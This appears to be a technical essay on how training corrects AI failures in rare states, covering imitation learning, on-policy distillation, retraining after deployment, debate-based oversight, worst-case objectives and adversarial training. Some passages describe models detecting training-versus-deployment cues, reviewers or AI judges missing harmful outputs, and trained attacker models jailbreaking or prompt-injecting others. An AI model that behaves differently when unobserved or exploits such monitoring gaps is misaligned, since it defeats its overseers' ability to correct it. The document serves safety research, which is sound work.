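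Corrections probably spread relatively well to strange combinations of ordinary events, such as an odd request followed by an odd tool error. The network has encountered each part in training, and nothing there has rewarded it for behaving badly when they coincide. States that reveal the difference between training and deployment, such as a date later than any in training or the absence of a grader, are more worrying because a policy can condition its behavior on that difference without losing any reward.

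Models already detect such cues. OpenAI found that, late in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model's written reasoning about grading could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training. Barzdukas and colleagues expect models to notice the differences between training and deployment more easily as they become more capable. If so, corrections would spread least reliably to the states developers have sampled least.

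## The view that errors can be corrected as the policy reaches them

When a policy drifts into unfamiliar states, training starts to sample them. Suppose an update makes a model reach a kind of state in one rollout in a thousand, up from one in a million. With batches of 4,096 rollouts, training now samples that kind of state about four times per batch instead of about once every 245 batches. On this view, nobody has to predict which states will matter, because training produces more examples of a state as the policy reaches it more often.

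The argument comes from research on teaching robots and game-playing programs by demonstration, where drift into unfamiliar states was a central difficulty.

### How copied behaviour drifts

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver, without rewards. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, records the expert's actions and trains the policy to predict them. But a good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge. When the policy makes a small error, it enters a state that the driver never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another error.

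Suppose a copy makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 while it is on the expert's path, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It will average 0.5 mistakes in a 100-step task and 48 in a 1,000-step task, so a task ten times as long produces almost a hundred times as many mistakes. If the copy could return to the path immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.01 mistakes in the shorter task and 0.1 in the longer one.

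Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound for behaviour cloning:

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{\star})+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The copy is $\pi$, the expert is $\pi^{\star}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the copy's error rate in the states that the expert visits. The extra cost can grow with the square of the *horizon* $T$, and in some tasks it does.

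### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy it.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
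5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions itself, because a weak policy would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better policy will never visit.

DAgger measures errors where the learner goes, and this changes the bound. If a policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits itself, then

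$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{\star})+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To see why, imagine that the learner controls the start of a run and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that it errs on that step. Going from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner takes $T$ such changes, which add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

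If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound is again quadratic in $T$, no better than that of behaviour cloning. The guarantee requires a suitable loss function, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and a single policy that can do well on the data from all the rounds.

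Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off under the learned policy.

In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The behaviour-cloning policy often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position missing from the demonstrations. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, but later policies learned to get free by training on the actions the expert chose for those states. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,250 units long.

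The expert rarely visited these states, but the learner visited them often. A state that the learner itself rarely visits contributes little to $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over visits. If the policy enters a state on one step in a million and always errs there, that adds only one in a million to $\varepsilon$, and DAgger will seldom query the expert about it.

### When the learner's own states are worth the trouble

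For a long time, the contrast between quadratic and linear growth was the standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the contrast partly reflects how earlier work had analysed behaviour cloning. They assumed that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner trains to maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions, the bound on its chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run doesn't depend on the run's length. A departure can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the learner's performance falls short of the expert's by an amount that grows at most linearly with $T$, even though the learner never queries the expert.

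Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert can't improve on this without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert.

Distillation, in which a small language model learns from a large one, often violates these assumptions because the small model may be unable to represent the large one's behaviour. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner that can question the expert along its own trajectories needs only to represent how much reward follows each action under the expert, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. A learner with the same ability but only fixed demonstrations can need far more data. In their control experiments, the benefit of interaction was largest when the learner's network was much smaller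 than the expert's. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also support this view. Errors grew strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger, and the paper attributed the growth more to learners that couldn't represent the expert than to a shortage of demonstrations.

Experts also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$ at each step, while the learner tries to match the expert without the noise. The paper proves that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With 1% noise and answers of $T = 5{,}000$ tokens, that factor is about $10^{22}$, which is roughly how many demonstrations it takes to find one without any noise. A learner that asks the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner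 itself reaches needs a number of rounds that grows at most with $T^2$, or 25 million here, leaving out other factors. This result assumes that the learner knows the noise distribution, although the paper extends it to unknown noise when the underlying expert is deterministic.

The case for training on the learner's own states therefore applies in fewer situations than it once seemed to, but it still applies to most language models, which learn from imperfect teachers, write long answers and are limited in size.

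### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning on written examples trains a language model to continue text that somebody else wrote. In use, the model continues its own text, mistakes included. *On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's idea to this mismatch. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then computes what it would have written next at every position. Training reduces the difference between the two:

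$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The states $s_t$ come from the student $\pi_S$. In practice, many developers use the difference in log-probability as each token's advantage. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token's advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.5)$, or about −2.3.

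Unlike a reward for the final answer, a teacher gives a separate signal at every token, even when every answer in a group fails. This directly addresses the problem of flat rewards, as long as the teacher's signal is good.

Nie tested whether the source of the states can matter more than the quality of the teacher. The base model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small, and the main task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nie first made a bad teacher by fine-tuning the base model too aggressively. The student then wrote partial answers, the teacher continued them for a short stretch, and the student learned to imitate those continuations. The scores, in percent, were:

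| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Degraded teacher | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Student of the degraded teacher | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests, though the teacher was its only source of supervision. Nie's explanation is that the teacher still gave useful local advice, but its own actions tended to lead it into bad states, which the student didn't visit.

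That may be right, but the experiment supports it only weakly. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, which test general knowledge, the student scored between the base model and the teacher, as it would if training had just moved it part of the way towards the teacher. Only the GSM8K result needs another explanation, and the student scored only 1.8 points above the base model there. A variant that matched the teacher one token at a time, without continuations, fell to 4.0%. Nie used one base model and one main task, and presents the results as evidence for a hypothesis.

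### One training problem, many states

If training corrects errors in the states the student reaches, a few prompts might be enough, as long as the student's answers to them vary. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single maths problem, with 64 new answers per update.

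They also measured how many kinds of state this reached. They took 12,000 prefixes from a run on the full set of about 17,000 problems, represented each by the teacher's internal activity at its last token, and grouped them into 200 clusters. They define *state coverage* as the share of these clusters that a run reaches at least once, so it doesn't reflect how often the run reaches each one.

After 300 updates, training on one problem had reached 71.5% of the clusters, most within the first 100 updates. Four problems reached 79.8%, and 16 problems chosen to differ from one another reached 98.9%. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 59.1% to 66.9% with one problem and to 70.8% with the full dataset. Training on 16 problems matched the full dataset. A problem that the student never solved during training worked about as well as one it nearly always solved. Even an empty prompt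 that only started the model reasoning came within about a point of the real problems.

However, a handful of visits to a state is apparently far from enough for the student to learn what the teacher would do there. The gap between student and teacher closed more and more slowly, at a similar pace for one problem and for 17,000. Even when Fu and colleagues fixed the training data at 64 answers written in advance, accuracy kept rising for about 200 updates.

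These results are encouraging for common kinds of reasoning but provide little evidence about rare failures. A state that makes up one in a million of the full run's prefixes had about a 1% chance of being among the 12,000 that defined the clusters, so the measure can't detect whether training missed it. Finer clusters also reveal more gaps. With 500 clusters instead of 200, coverage from one problem fell to 56.4%, and coverage from 16 problems fell to 90.4%.

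### When the teacher continues a mistake

DAgger assumes an expert that can give the right action in any state the learner reaches, but a teacher model may not be able to. If a student's solution contains a wrong step, the teacher's most likely next token may build on that step instead of correcting it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it got wrong at least a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they compared, even though the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. The same software raised a weaker student's score on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. They conclude that distillation works when most of the student's prefixes are correct and can reinforce errors when most are not.

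The size of the effect is very uncertain. Their main test has only 30 problems, and three evaluations of the same untrained student gave 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0%. The eight declines are also weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would be, because the configurations have so much in common. Wrong prefixes alone can't explain the decline, since Fu and colleagues' student improved by practising on a problem for which all its answers were wrong. Yang and colleagues' student was already strong, so it may have had less to learn from a teacher's style of reasoning and more ability to lose.

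*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that teachers struggle with some prefixes. It had teachers finish student solutions from various points. When the student was heading for a wrong answer, teachers that took over later succeeded much less often. The paper therefore trains on the whole of a correct answer but only on the beginning of a wrong one, which protects the student from poor guidance but reduces coverage. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), which trains only on the beginnings of answers to save computing time, warns that behaviour that usually appears later, such as refusals and self-correction, may get too little training.

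Longer teacher continuations, as in Nie's experiment, involve a similar compromise. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) found that the teacher generally becomes more certain as it continues, but that each token it writes leads further from the states the student will visit on its own. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead trains the teacher before distillation begins, using reinforcement learning to teach it to reach correct answers from prefixes the student wrote.

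*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) studied agents that use tools. It took the late states where student and teacher disagreed most and let the teacher act from there. In every environment, the teacher did better than the student had from the same states. In the terms of DAgger's bound, the student's mistakes were often recoverable, and the teacher was able to recover from them. But in ordinary distillation the teacher only scores the student's tokens one at a time, and those scores can fail to convey a recovery that takes many steps.

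### Correction after release

Training can also continue during deployment. If a developer keeps collecting the decisions a model makes in use, scoring them and retraining on them, the training states come from the same distribution as the deployment states, though they lag behind it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a setting in which this would be enough. Decisions are *low-stakes* if no small number of them matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. The goal is then to limit how much value is lost compared with using an aligned system, one that acts as its developers intend. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate Christiano's bound on that loss:

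$$O\big(\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}\big)$$

- $T$ is the total number of decisions.
- $\rho$ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the outcome, assuming aligned behaviour afterwards.
- $k$ is the *latency*, the number of decisions that pass before a version retrained on a given decision is in use.
- $O$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions raises it only tenfold, and the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

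Distribution shift does little harm in this setting, even if nobody foresees it. Suppose users start sending a new kind of request that the model handles badly. The model keeps making mistakes for about $k$ decisions, each adding at most $\rho$ to the total loss, until a version trained on the new requests replaces it. If that one retraining is enough, the total loss from the shift is at most about $\rho k$.

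Like the derivation of DAgger's bound, this one replaces an aligned system's decisions with the model's, one at a time. This splits the total loss into a sum of single-decision differences, and $\rho$ limits each difference just as $u$ did. Online learning theory, which studies learners that make decisions and receive feedback in turn, then limits the sum. For a *convex* loss, which has no poor local minima where training could get stuck, gradient descent loses at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ more than the best fixed choice of parameters.

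### Where the argument is heuristic

A neural network's loss is not convex, so there is no such proof for language models. Christiano instead compares the model with the best one that training could find. If gradient descent gets stuck, this should hold back aligned and misaligned models alike. The argument is plausible but depends on aligned behaviour being about as easy to learn as the alternatives.

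Retraining could keep falling behind. For example, after each round of retraining, Barzdukas and colleagues' model with yearly cutoffs mostly refused the next year's questions. In a low-stakes setting, a developer could tolerate that failure every year.

The derivation also assumes an objective that gives the true value of every decision. Real feedback is less accurate, and the consequences of some decisions take years to appear.

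Even for convex losses, the bound is of little use at the scale of a popular chatbot. With 100 million decisions a day and seven days before retraining, $k$ is 700 million. Ignoring the constant factor, $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is then larger than the worst possible loss, $\rho T$, until $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which would take about 13 million years.

The dependence on delay can be improved. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{kT}$ for a constant delay and convex losses. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) achieves essentially the same rate with an algorithm that doesn't need to know in advance how curved the losses are. In the chatbot example, this rate would limit the average loss per decision after one year to about 14% of $\rho$, again ignoring constants.

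These bounds hold even if an adversary changes the decisions in the worst possible way, and ordinary users are less hostile. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay multiplies the loss in adversarial problems but only adds to it when the data come from a fixed random process. The practical case for retraining therefore depends more on the expectation that models adapt quickly to new data than on the formula.

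### What a week's delay allows

The low-stakes argument doesn't require training to remove a rare failure, only that the failure be cheap. At 100 million decisions a day, these are the average numbers of failures before a retrained model arrives:

| Delay | Failures at one in a million | Failures at one in a billion | Chance of at least one at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
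| One day | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Seven days | 700 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Thirty days | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

If each failure is a mistaken $50 refund, 700 failures cost $35,000, which a company that makes 100 million decisions a day can absorb while it retrains the model. But if a single failure could do irreversible harm, even an average of 0.7 failures is far too many.

Retraining more often doesn't solve the second case. A failure with a probability of one in a billion first happens after ten days on average, whether the developer retrains every week or every hour. More frequent retraining prevents repetitions, but it can't prevent the first failure, which supplies the training example.

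### Failures nobody notices

The delay also starts later than the table suggests, because somebody has to notice a failure before training can correct it. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen decisions a day and recognise every failure they see. They would find a one-in-a-million failure about once every 100 days, and by then it would have happened 10,000 times. They would find a one-in-a-billion failure about once every 270 years.

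Users report some failures much sooner than others, particularly obvious ones such as a deleted file. They are less likely to report an invented citation they never check or flattery they enjoy. If such answers receive higher rewards, retraining on deployment data makes them more common.

Buhl and colleagues try to deal with both delay and detection in their sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. AI models evaluate each of the agent's answers and actions by debating them, and the company regularly retrains the agent on the results. The agent works in an isolated data centre that the company resets after a fixed period, which limits how much its mistakes can accumulate.

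They worry most about an agent that produces harmful outputs where the judges can't recognise them. In that case, the latency is effectively infinite, and many individually harmless actions could add up to serious harm. They don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument, and they say the part about online training fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm.

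The sketch adds a check before the company uses the agent's finished research papers, which matter more than its individual steps. A separately trained model debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed one bad paper in ten, all five of five debates would miss only one in 100,000. But debates between copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same things, so the real miss rate could be much higher.

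Such a check can stop a bad output even if the model has never learned to avoid it. To teach the model before it first fails in use, the developer has to produce the rare state, or something close to it, during training.

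## The view that training must seek out rare states

A developer who suspects that an agent mishandles corrupted data can corrupt a database on purpose and train the agent on what it does next. On this view, developers should change which states are sampled in training rather than wait for rare ones to turn up. Researchers have done this by starting rollouts in chosen states, making unusual events common in a simulator, training on the worst outcomes, and searching for prompts or answers that show a model failing.

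### More samples or more weight

Suppose a policy reaches some state once in a million rollouts, and a developer arranges for one training rollout in ten to pass through it. The state is now 100,000 times too common. Importance sampling can undo this by giving each of these rollouts a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. On average, the state then contributes 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001 of a full update per rollout, exactly as much as before. The developer could also skip the correction and give these rollouts full weight. For batches of 4,096 rollouts, the options compare as follows:

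| | Ordinary sampling | Sampled at 0.1, weight 0.00001 | Sampled at 0.1, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per batch that contain the state | 0.004 | 410 | 410 |
| Average contribution per rollout | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Typical error of a batch, relative to that average | 1,600% | 5% | 5% |
| Steps to reduce a failure there from 50% to 1% | 54 million | 54 million | 540 |

The last row uses the formula for exact updates given earlier, with the same step size. Importance sampling gives the learner good information about the state but doesn't make the expected update any larger. Training has to weight the state by more than its share of rollouts to correct it faster, and this changes the objective.

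Training on rare states more often need not lower the average reward if the policy can behave differently in them, but it does if the policy can't tell them apart from common ones. Suppose answering a certain question earns one point, except that once in a million times the person asking is dangerous and answering loses 1,000 points. Refusing always earns zero. At the true frequencies, answering earns 0.999 points on average. If dangerous people make up a tenth of the training conversations, and those conversations aren't down-weighted to match their true frequency, answering averages about −99 points in training. The policy therefore learns to refuse everyone, which earns zero instead of 0.999 points per conversation at the true frequencies.

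The value of that trade depends on whether 1,000 points was a fair measure of the harm. Multiplying the penalty by about 100,000 would produce the same refusals without changing the sampling, but training would still have to include a dangerous person for the policy to learn from the penalty.

Reducing sampling noise helps with common actions too. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (Corrado and Hanna, 2026) gives an example in which two equally likely actions are worth 20 and 15 points. If a batch contains four samples of the better action and six of the worse one, the update favours the worse one, because 0.4 × 20 is less than 0.6 × 15. The paper's method corrects this by sampling underrepresented actions more often, and agents trained with it learned simulated robot tasks from less data. But the method is designed to match the policy's action frequencies,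 so an action with a one-in-a-million probability would still appear about once in a million samples.

### Starting in chosen states

The robot in the corridor reaches cell 7 once in a million runs. If training starts it in a random cell from 1 to 6 instead, it reaches cell 7 about once in 54 runs. The distribution of starting states for training rollouts is called a *restart distribution*. A restart distribution that gives every state some probability keeps the mismatch coefficient finite, which many convergence proofs for policy gradients require.

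Many tasks only allow a start from the beginning, though. *Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) builds a restart distribution from that single start. A random policy explores first, and the algorithm identifies the states it visits poorly. The algorithm then ignores the real task and trains a policy with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else. The next round starts partly from the states reached so far and looks for states that are still poorly visited. To begin a training rollout on the real task, the exploratory policies run until they reach some state, and the policy learning the task takes over from there.

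Miani and colleagues proved a limit on how often even the best policy could visit the states that this process still misses. Their method also improved two standard algorithms on two small, hard-to-explore tasks, one of them from Agarwal and colleagues' paper. The guarantee works well for average reward, because a rarely visited state can barely affect the average when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It is less reassuring when a single failure could be disastrous, because training can still miss rare states.

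For a language model, restarting is often easy, since a developer can save any conversation and let the model continue it. For an agent, the developer must also restore files and databases to match the saved text, which takes more work. Choosing which conversations to restart from is harder. Counting visits helps little when nearly every long prefix is new, so the developer has to decide which kinds of prefix matter. Miani and colleagues warn that restarts unrelated to the task can lead to a very different solution. A small model that spends half its training on strange tool errors may get worse at other tasks.

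### Making rare events common in a simulator

Some rare states arise whatever the policy does. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied cases such as a link failing in a computer network. They assumed a simulator in which the developer can change the event's probability but nothing else. If the true probability is $\varepsilon$ and the simulator uses $\hat\varepsilon$, the importance weights are

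$$w=\frac{\varepsilon}{\hat\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the event occurs},\qquad w=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

Their algorithm starts with $\hat\varepsilon=1/2$ and adjusts it towards the event's share of the total reward or penalty. Suppose a link fails on one step in 10,000, with a penalty of 1,000 points, and every other step has a penalty of one point. If we ignore later consequences, failures account for 0.1 of about 1.1 points per step, so the simulator would make the link fail on about 9% of steps.

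Frank and colleagues used this to evaluate a fixed policy, and they assumed that the developer already knows which event matters and how often it really happens. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) relaxed the first assumption and also trained the policy. Their algorithm controls simulator settings, such as wind speed, and learns which values make the estimated gradient least noisy. If storms contribute a lot to the gradient, sampling more of them reduces the noise, so the algorithm can learn to do this without the developer specifying in advance that storms matter.

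They tested it on a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the hill was shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary policy gradient method improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. The new algorithm learned to sample the rare event in about 80% of episodes and did much better overall, although it learned more slowly in normal ones. In another test, the policy couldn't observe which kind of episode it was in, so it had to behave the same way in both. The algorithm then raised the event's frequency to about 90% and soon caught up in normal episodes too, because what the policy learned in one kind of episode helped in the other.

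The rare event was already a large part of the objective, accounting for roughly 90% of the total penalty at the true frequencies. This may explain why correction was fast even though the importance weights kept the objective at average reward. The algorithm also divides each parameter's step by an estimate of the reward's curvature. For a parameter that matters only in the rare event, the gradient and the curvature both shrink with the event's probability, so the probability cancels, much as in the natural policy gradient. The ordinary method in the comparison used the same division and still failed, so the extra samples were essential. A language model probably has few parameters that matter only in one rare state, so the cancellation would help less there.

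### Training on the worst outcomes

Another approach keeps the sampling as it is and changes the objective. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent form that makes the weighting visible:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

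The threshold $\eta$ marks where the bad outcomes begin, and CVaR multiplies any shortfall below it by $1/\alpha$. If a policy earns −1 once in a million attempts and 0 otherwise, its average reward is −0.000001. With $\alpha=0.01$, its CVaR is −0.0001, so the failure counts 100 times as much as it does in the average.

CVaR strengthens the expected correction but doesn't change the sampling, so the failure is no easier to find and the information about it is still missing. Importance sampling provides that information without strengthening the expected correction.

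The standard way to optimise CVaR is to draw a batch of episodes and keep only the worst fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 400 episodes, the update uses 20. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that sampling directly from the worst outcomes, with importance weights, would give the same average gradient with at most $\alpha$ times the variance, which is at least a twentyfold reduction in this example.

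They also found that training only on bad outcomes can stop a policy from learning at all. In their test maze, a short route to the goal passes a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and takes 32 points on average. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses one, up to a limit of 32. The short route has the best average score, but a longer one is safer. Early in training, about 90% of episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard and earn the same low score. The worst 5% then all have the same score and provide no gradient, and the optimiser never learns from an episode that took the long route. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They proved that, with 400 episodes per batch, a policy whose worst 25% of outcomes are tied has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping within a million steps.

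The remedy handles the conditions separately from the policy's behaviour. The sampler picks difficult conditions, such as a maze with a guard who imposes a large penalty. The optimiser first uses all the episodes under those conditions, then gradually restricts training to the worst ones. This achieved better average rewards and CVaR than the standard method on the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task.

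Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to language models. They note that a limit on average harmfulness lets very safe answers offset a few terrible ones. An earlier method by Chaudhary and colleagues trains on the low-reward answers among those sampled, but fixes $\alpha$ in advance. A small $\alpha$ can make a model needlessly cautious in casual conversation or creative writing, while a large one may be too lax for medical advice. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the user can choose the level of caution. Feeding $\alpha$ into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt. On models with up to eight billion parameters, this approach worked about as well as training a separate model for each level.

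Their objective takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. It gives extra weight to answers the model rarely writes, but not to prompts that users rarely send. If the model always fails on a prompt that users send one time in a million, that prompt still counts for only a millionth of the average.

### RePULSe

Zhao, Li and colleagues combine both changes in a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to find bad answers and gives those answers extra weight when it updates the first. The goal is to make bad answers less likely with as little loss of average reward as possible.

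For each prompt, the method defines a *target distribution* over answers $y$:

$$\sigma(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to low-reward answers. Suppose a policy almost always gives answers with a reward of 5 but gives one with a reward of −5 once in a million attempts. With $\beta=1$, the bad answer makes up about 2% of the target distribution, and with $\beta=2$ it makes up 99.8%. Because the formula also includes $\pi(y)$, the target gives more weight, among equally bad answers, to those the current policy is more likely to give, and it changes as the policy learns.

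Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the second model, the *proposal*, learns to approximate it. It can start as a copy of the policy. Its training penalises it for missing parts of the target, which encourages it to find many kinds of bad answer instead of repeating one. Importance weights then correct for the remaining difference between the proposal and the target. Because these weights don't convert the samples back to the policy's frequencies, they don't shrink the bad answer's influence to one in a million.

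The policy's update adds a second term to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of answers that score above a baseline $b$ and lowers the probability of the others. The second term lowers the probability of answers from the target distribution, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Zhao, Li and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average reward too much.

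They also worked out that, in expectation, the second term equals an extra penalty on bad answers, divided by the current frequency of such answers. With a simpler target that contains only answers below a reward threshold, each failure gets a penalty of $\lambda$ divided by the failure probability. At $\lambda=0.1$ and a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100,000 points. As the failure becomes rarer, the penalty grows just enough to keep the pressure against it constant.

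In the earlier two-action example, the ordinary exact gradient needs about 500,000 steps to reduce a failure probability from 0.5 to one in a million for a policy that visits the state on every rollout. With the same step size, $\lambda=0.1$ and perfect samples from the target, the second term alone needs about 74 steps. This is the best case, because real proposals are far from perfect.

### How well RePULSe works

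In their first experiment, Zhao, Li and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small and old language model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and a failure was any completion that contained a token from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Because the completions were so short, the team could calculate the exact probability of failure by checking about 50,000 possible first tokens.

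Two standard algorithms reduced the failure probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and finished much lower, with nearly the same average reward. This is the clearest evidence for the view, because it doesn't depend on counting sampled failures, which are rare. By the end, the policy typically produced "member member", and the proposal followed "member" with a mild insult that wasn't on the list, presumably because the listed words had become so unlikely.

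Two further experiments used 20,000 prompts, some harmless and some written to provoke bad answers. SmolLM-135M-Instruct wrote up to 20 tokens per answer, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote up to 100. A reward model scored the answers. Scores below −5 for the smaller model and below −7 for the larger one counted as failures, and these thresholds mostly picked out egregious answers. The researchers gave every method the same total number of samples. Because RePULSe needs samples from two models at each step, it made half as many policy updates as the alternatives.

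RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and failures on new prompts. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only among settings with low failure rates. One alternative that used the same loss but drew its samples from the policy instead of a trained proposal did worse, so the search itself contributed. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with GCG, an algorithm that finds a string of tokens to append to a prompt, though that test used only ten prompts.

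The failure rates in these experiments are much higher than one in a million. Each trained version of the larger model wrote 10,000 test answers, so a one-in-a-million failure would usually not have appeared in the test. Only the two-token experiment measured very small probabilities, and it used a single prompt.

Some loss of average reward is unavoidable in the larger experiments because they include a common penalty for moving away from the original model, which helps keep the text fluent. With this penalty, the policy with the highest total score still fails sometimes. In the larger model's settings, if a bad answer scores ten points below a good one, the best policy still has about 1/150 of the original odds of giving it. Any policy with fewer failures must have a lower total score, so RePULSe can reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

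Zhao, Li and colleagues also say the results probably depend on training long enough that further ordinary updates help little. When they weakened the penalty, training took longer to settle, and RePULSe fell well behind methods given twice as many updates. They expect the proposal to have more trouble with large, well-trained models, because a model that seldom fails gives the proposal few bad answers to learn from.

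### Searching for prompts

RePULSe searches for bad answers to given prompts, while *adversarial training* searches for prompts that cause bad answers and then trains the model on those prompts. The effect is similar to that of a restart distribution, except that an adversary chooses the starting states. The prompts enter training without an importance correction, so adversarial training also changes the objective.

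A search can find far more failures than ordinary sampling. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an attacking model to rewrite 1,125 harmful requests so that other models will answer them. It reports that 3,200 training steps raised the attacker's success rate from 21.84% to 67.75% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 13% to 32% against another model. Both models had these failures from the start, in states that the untrained attacker seldom found.

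Willingness to say harmful things isn't enough to make a good attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that models whose safety training had been removed performed poorly at attacking other models. Adversarial training can also leave a model vulnerable. In the paper's comparison of defences, a model defended by an earlier self-play method still failed against 16.8% of attacks on one standard test and 41.1% on another.

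*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI. The company trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs, and used it in training GPT-5.6. Much of the work concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. Raising the sampling temperature can't produce states that contain these hidden instructions.

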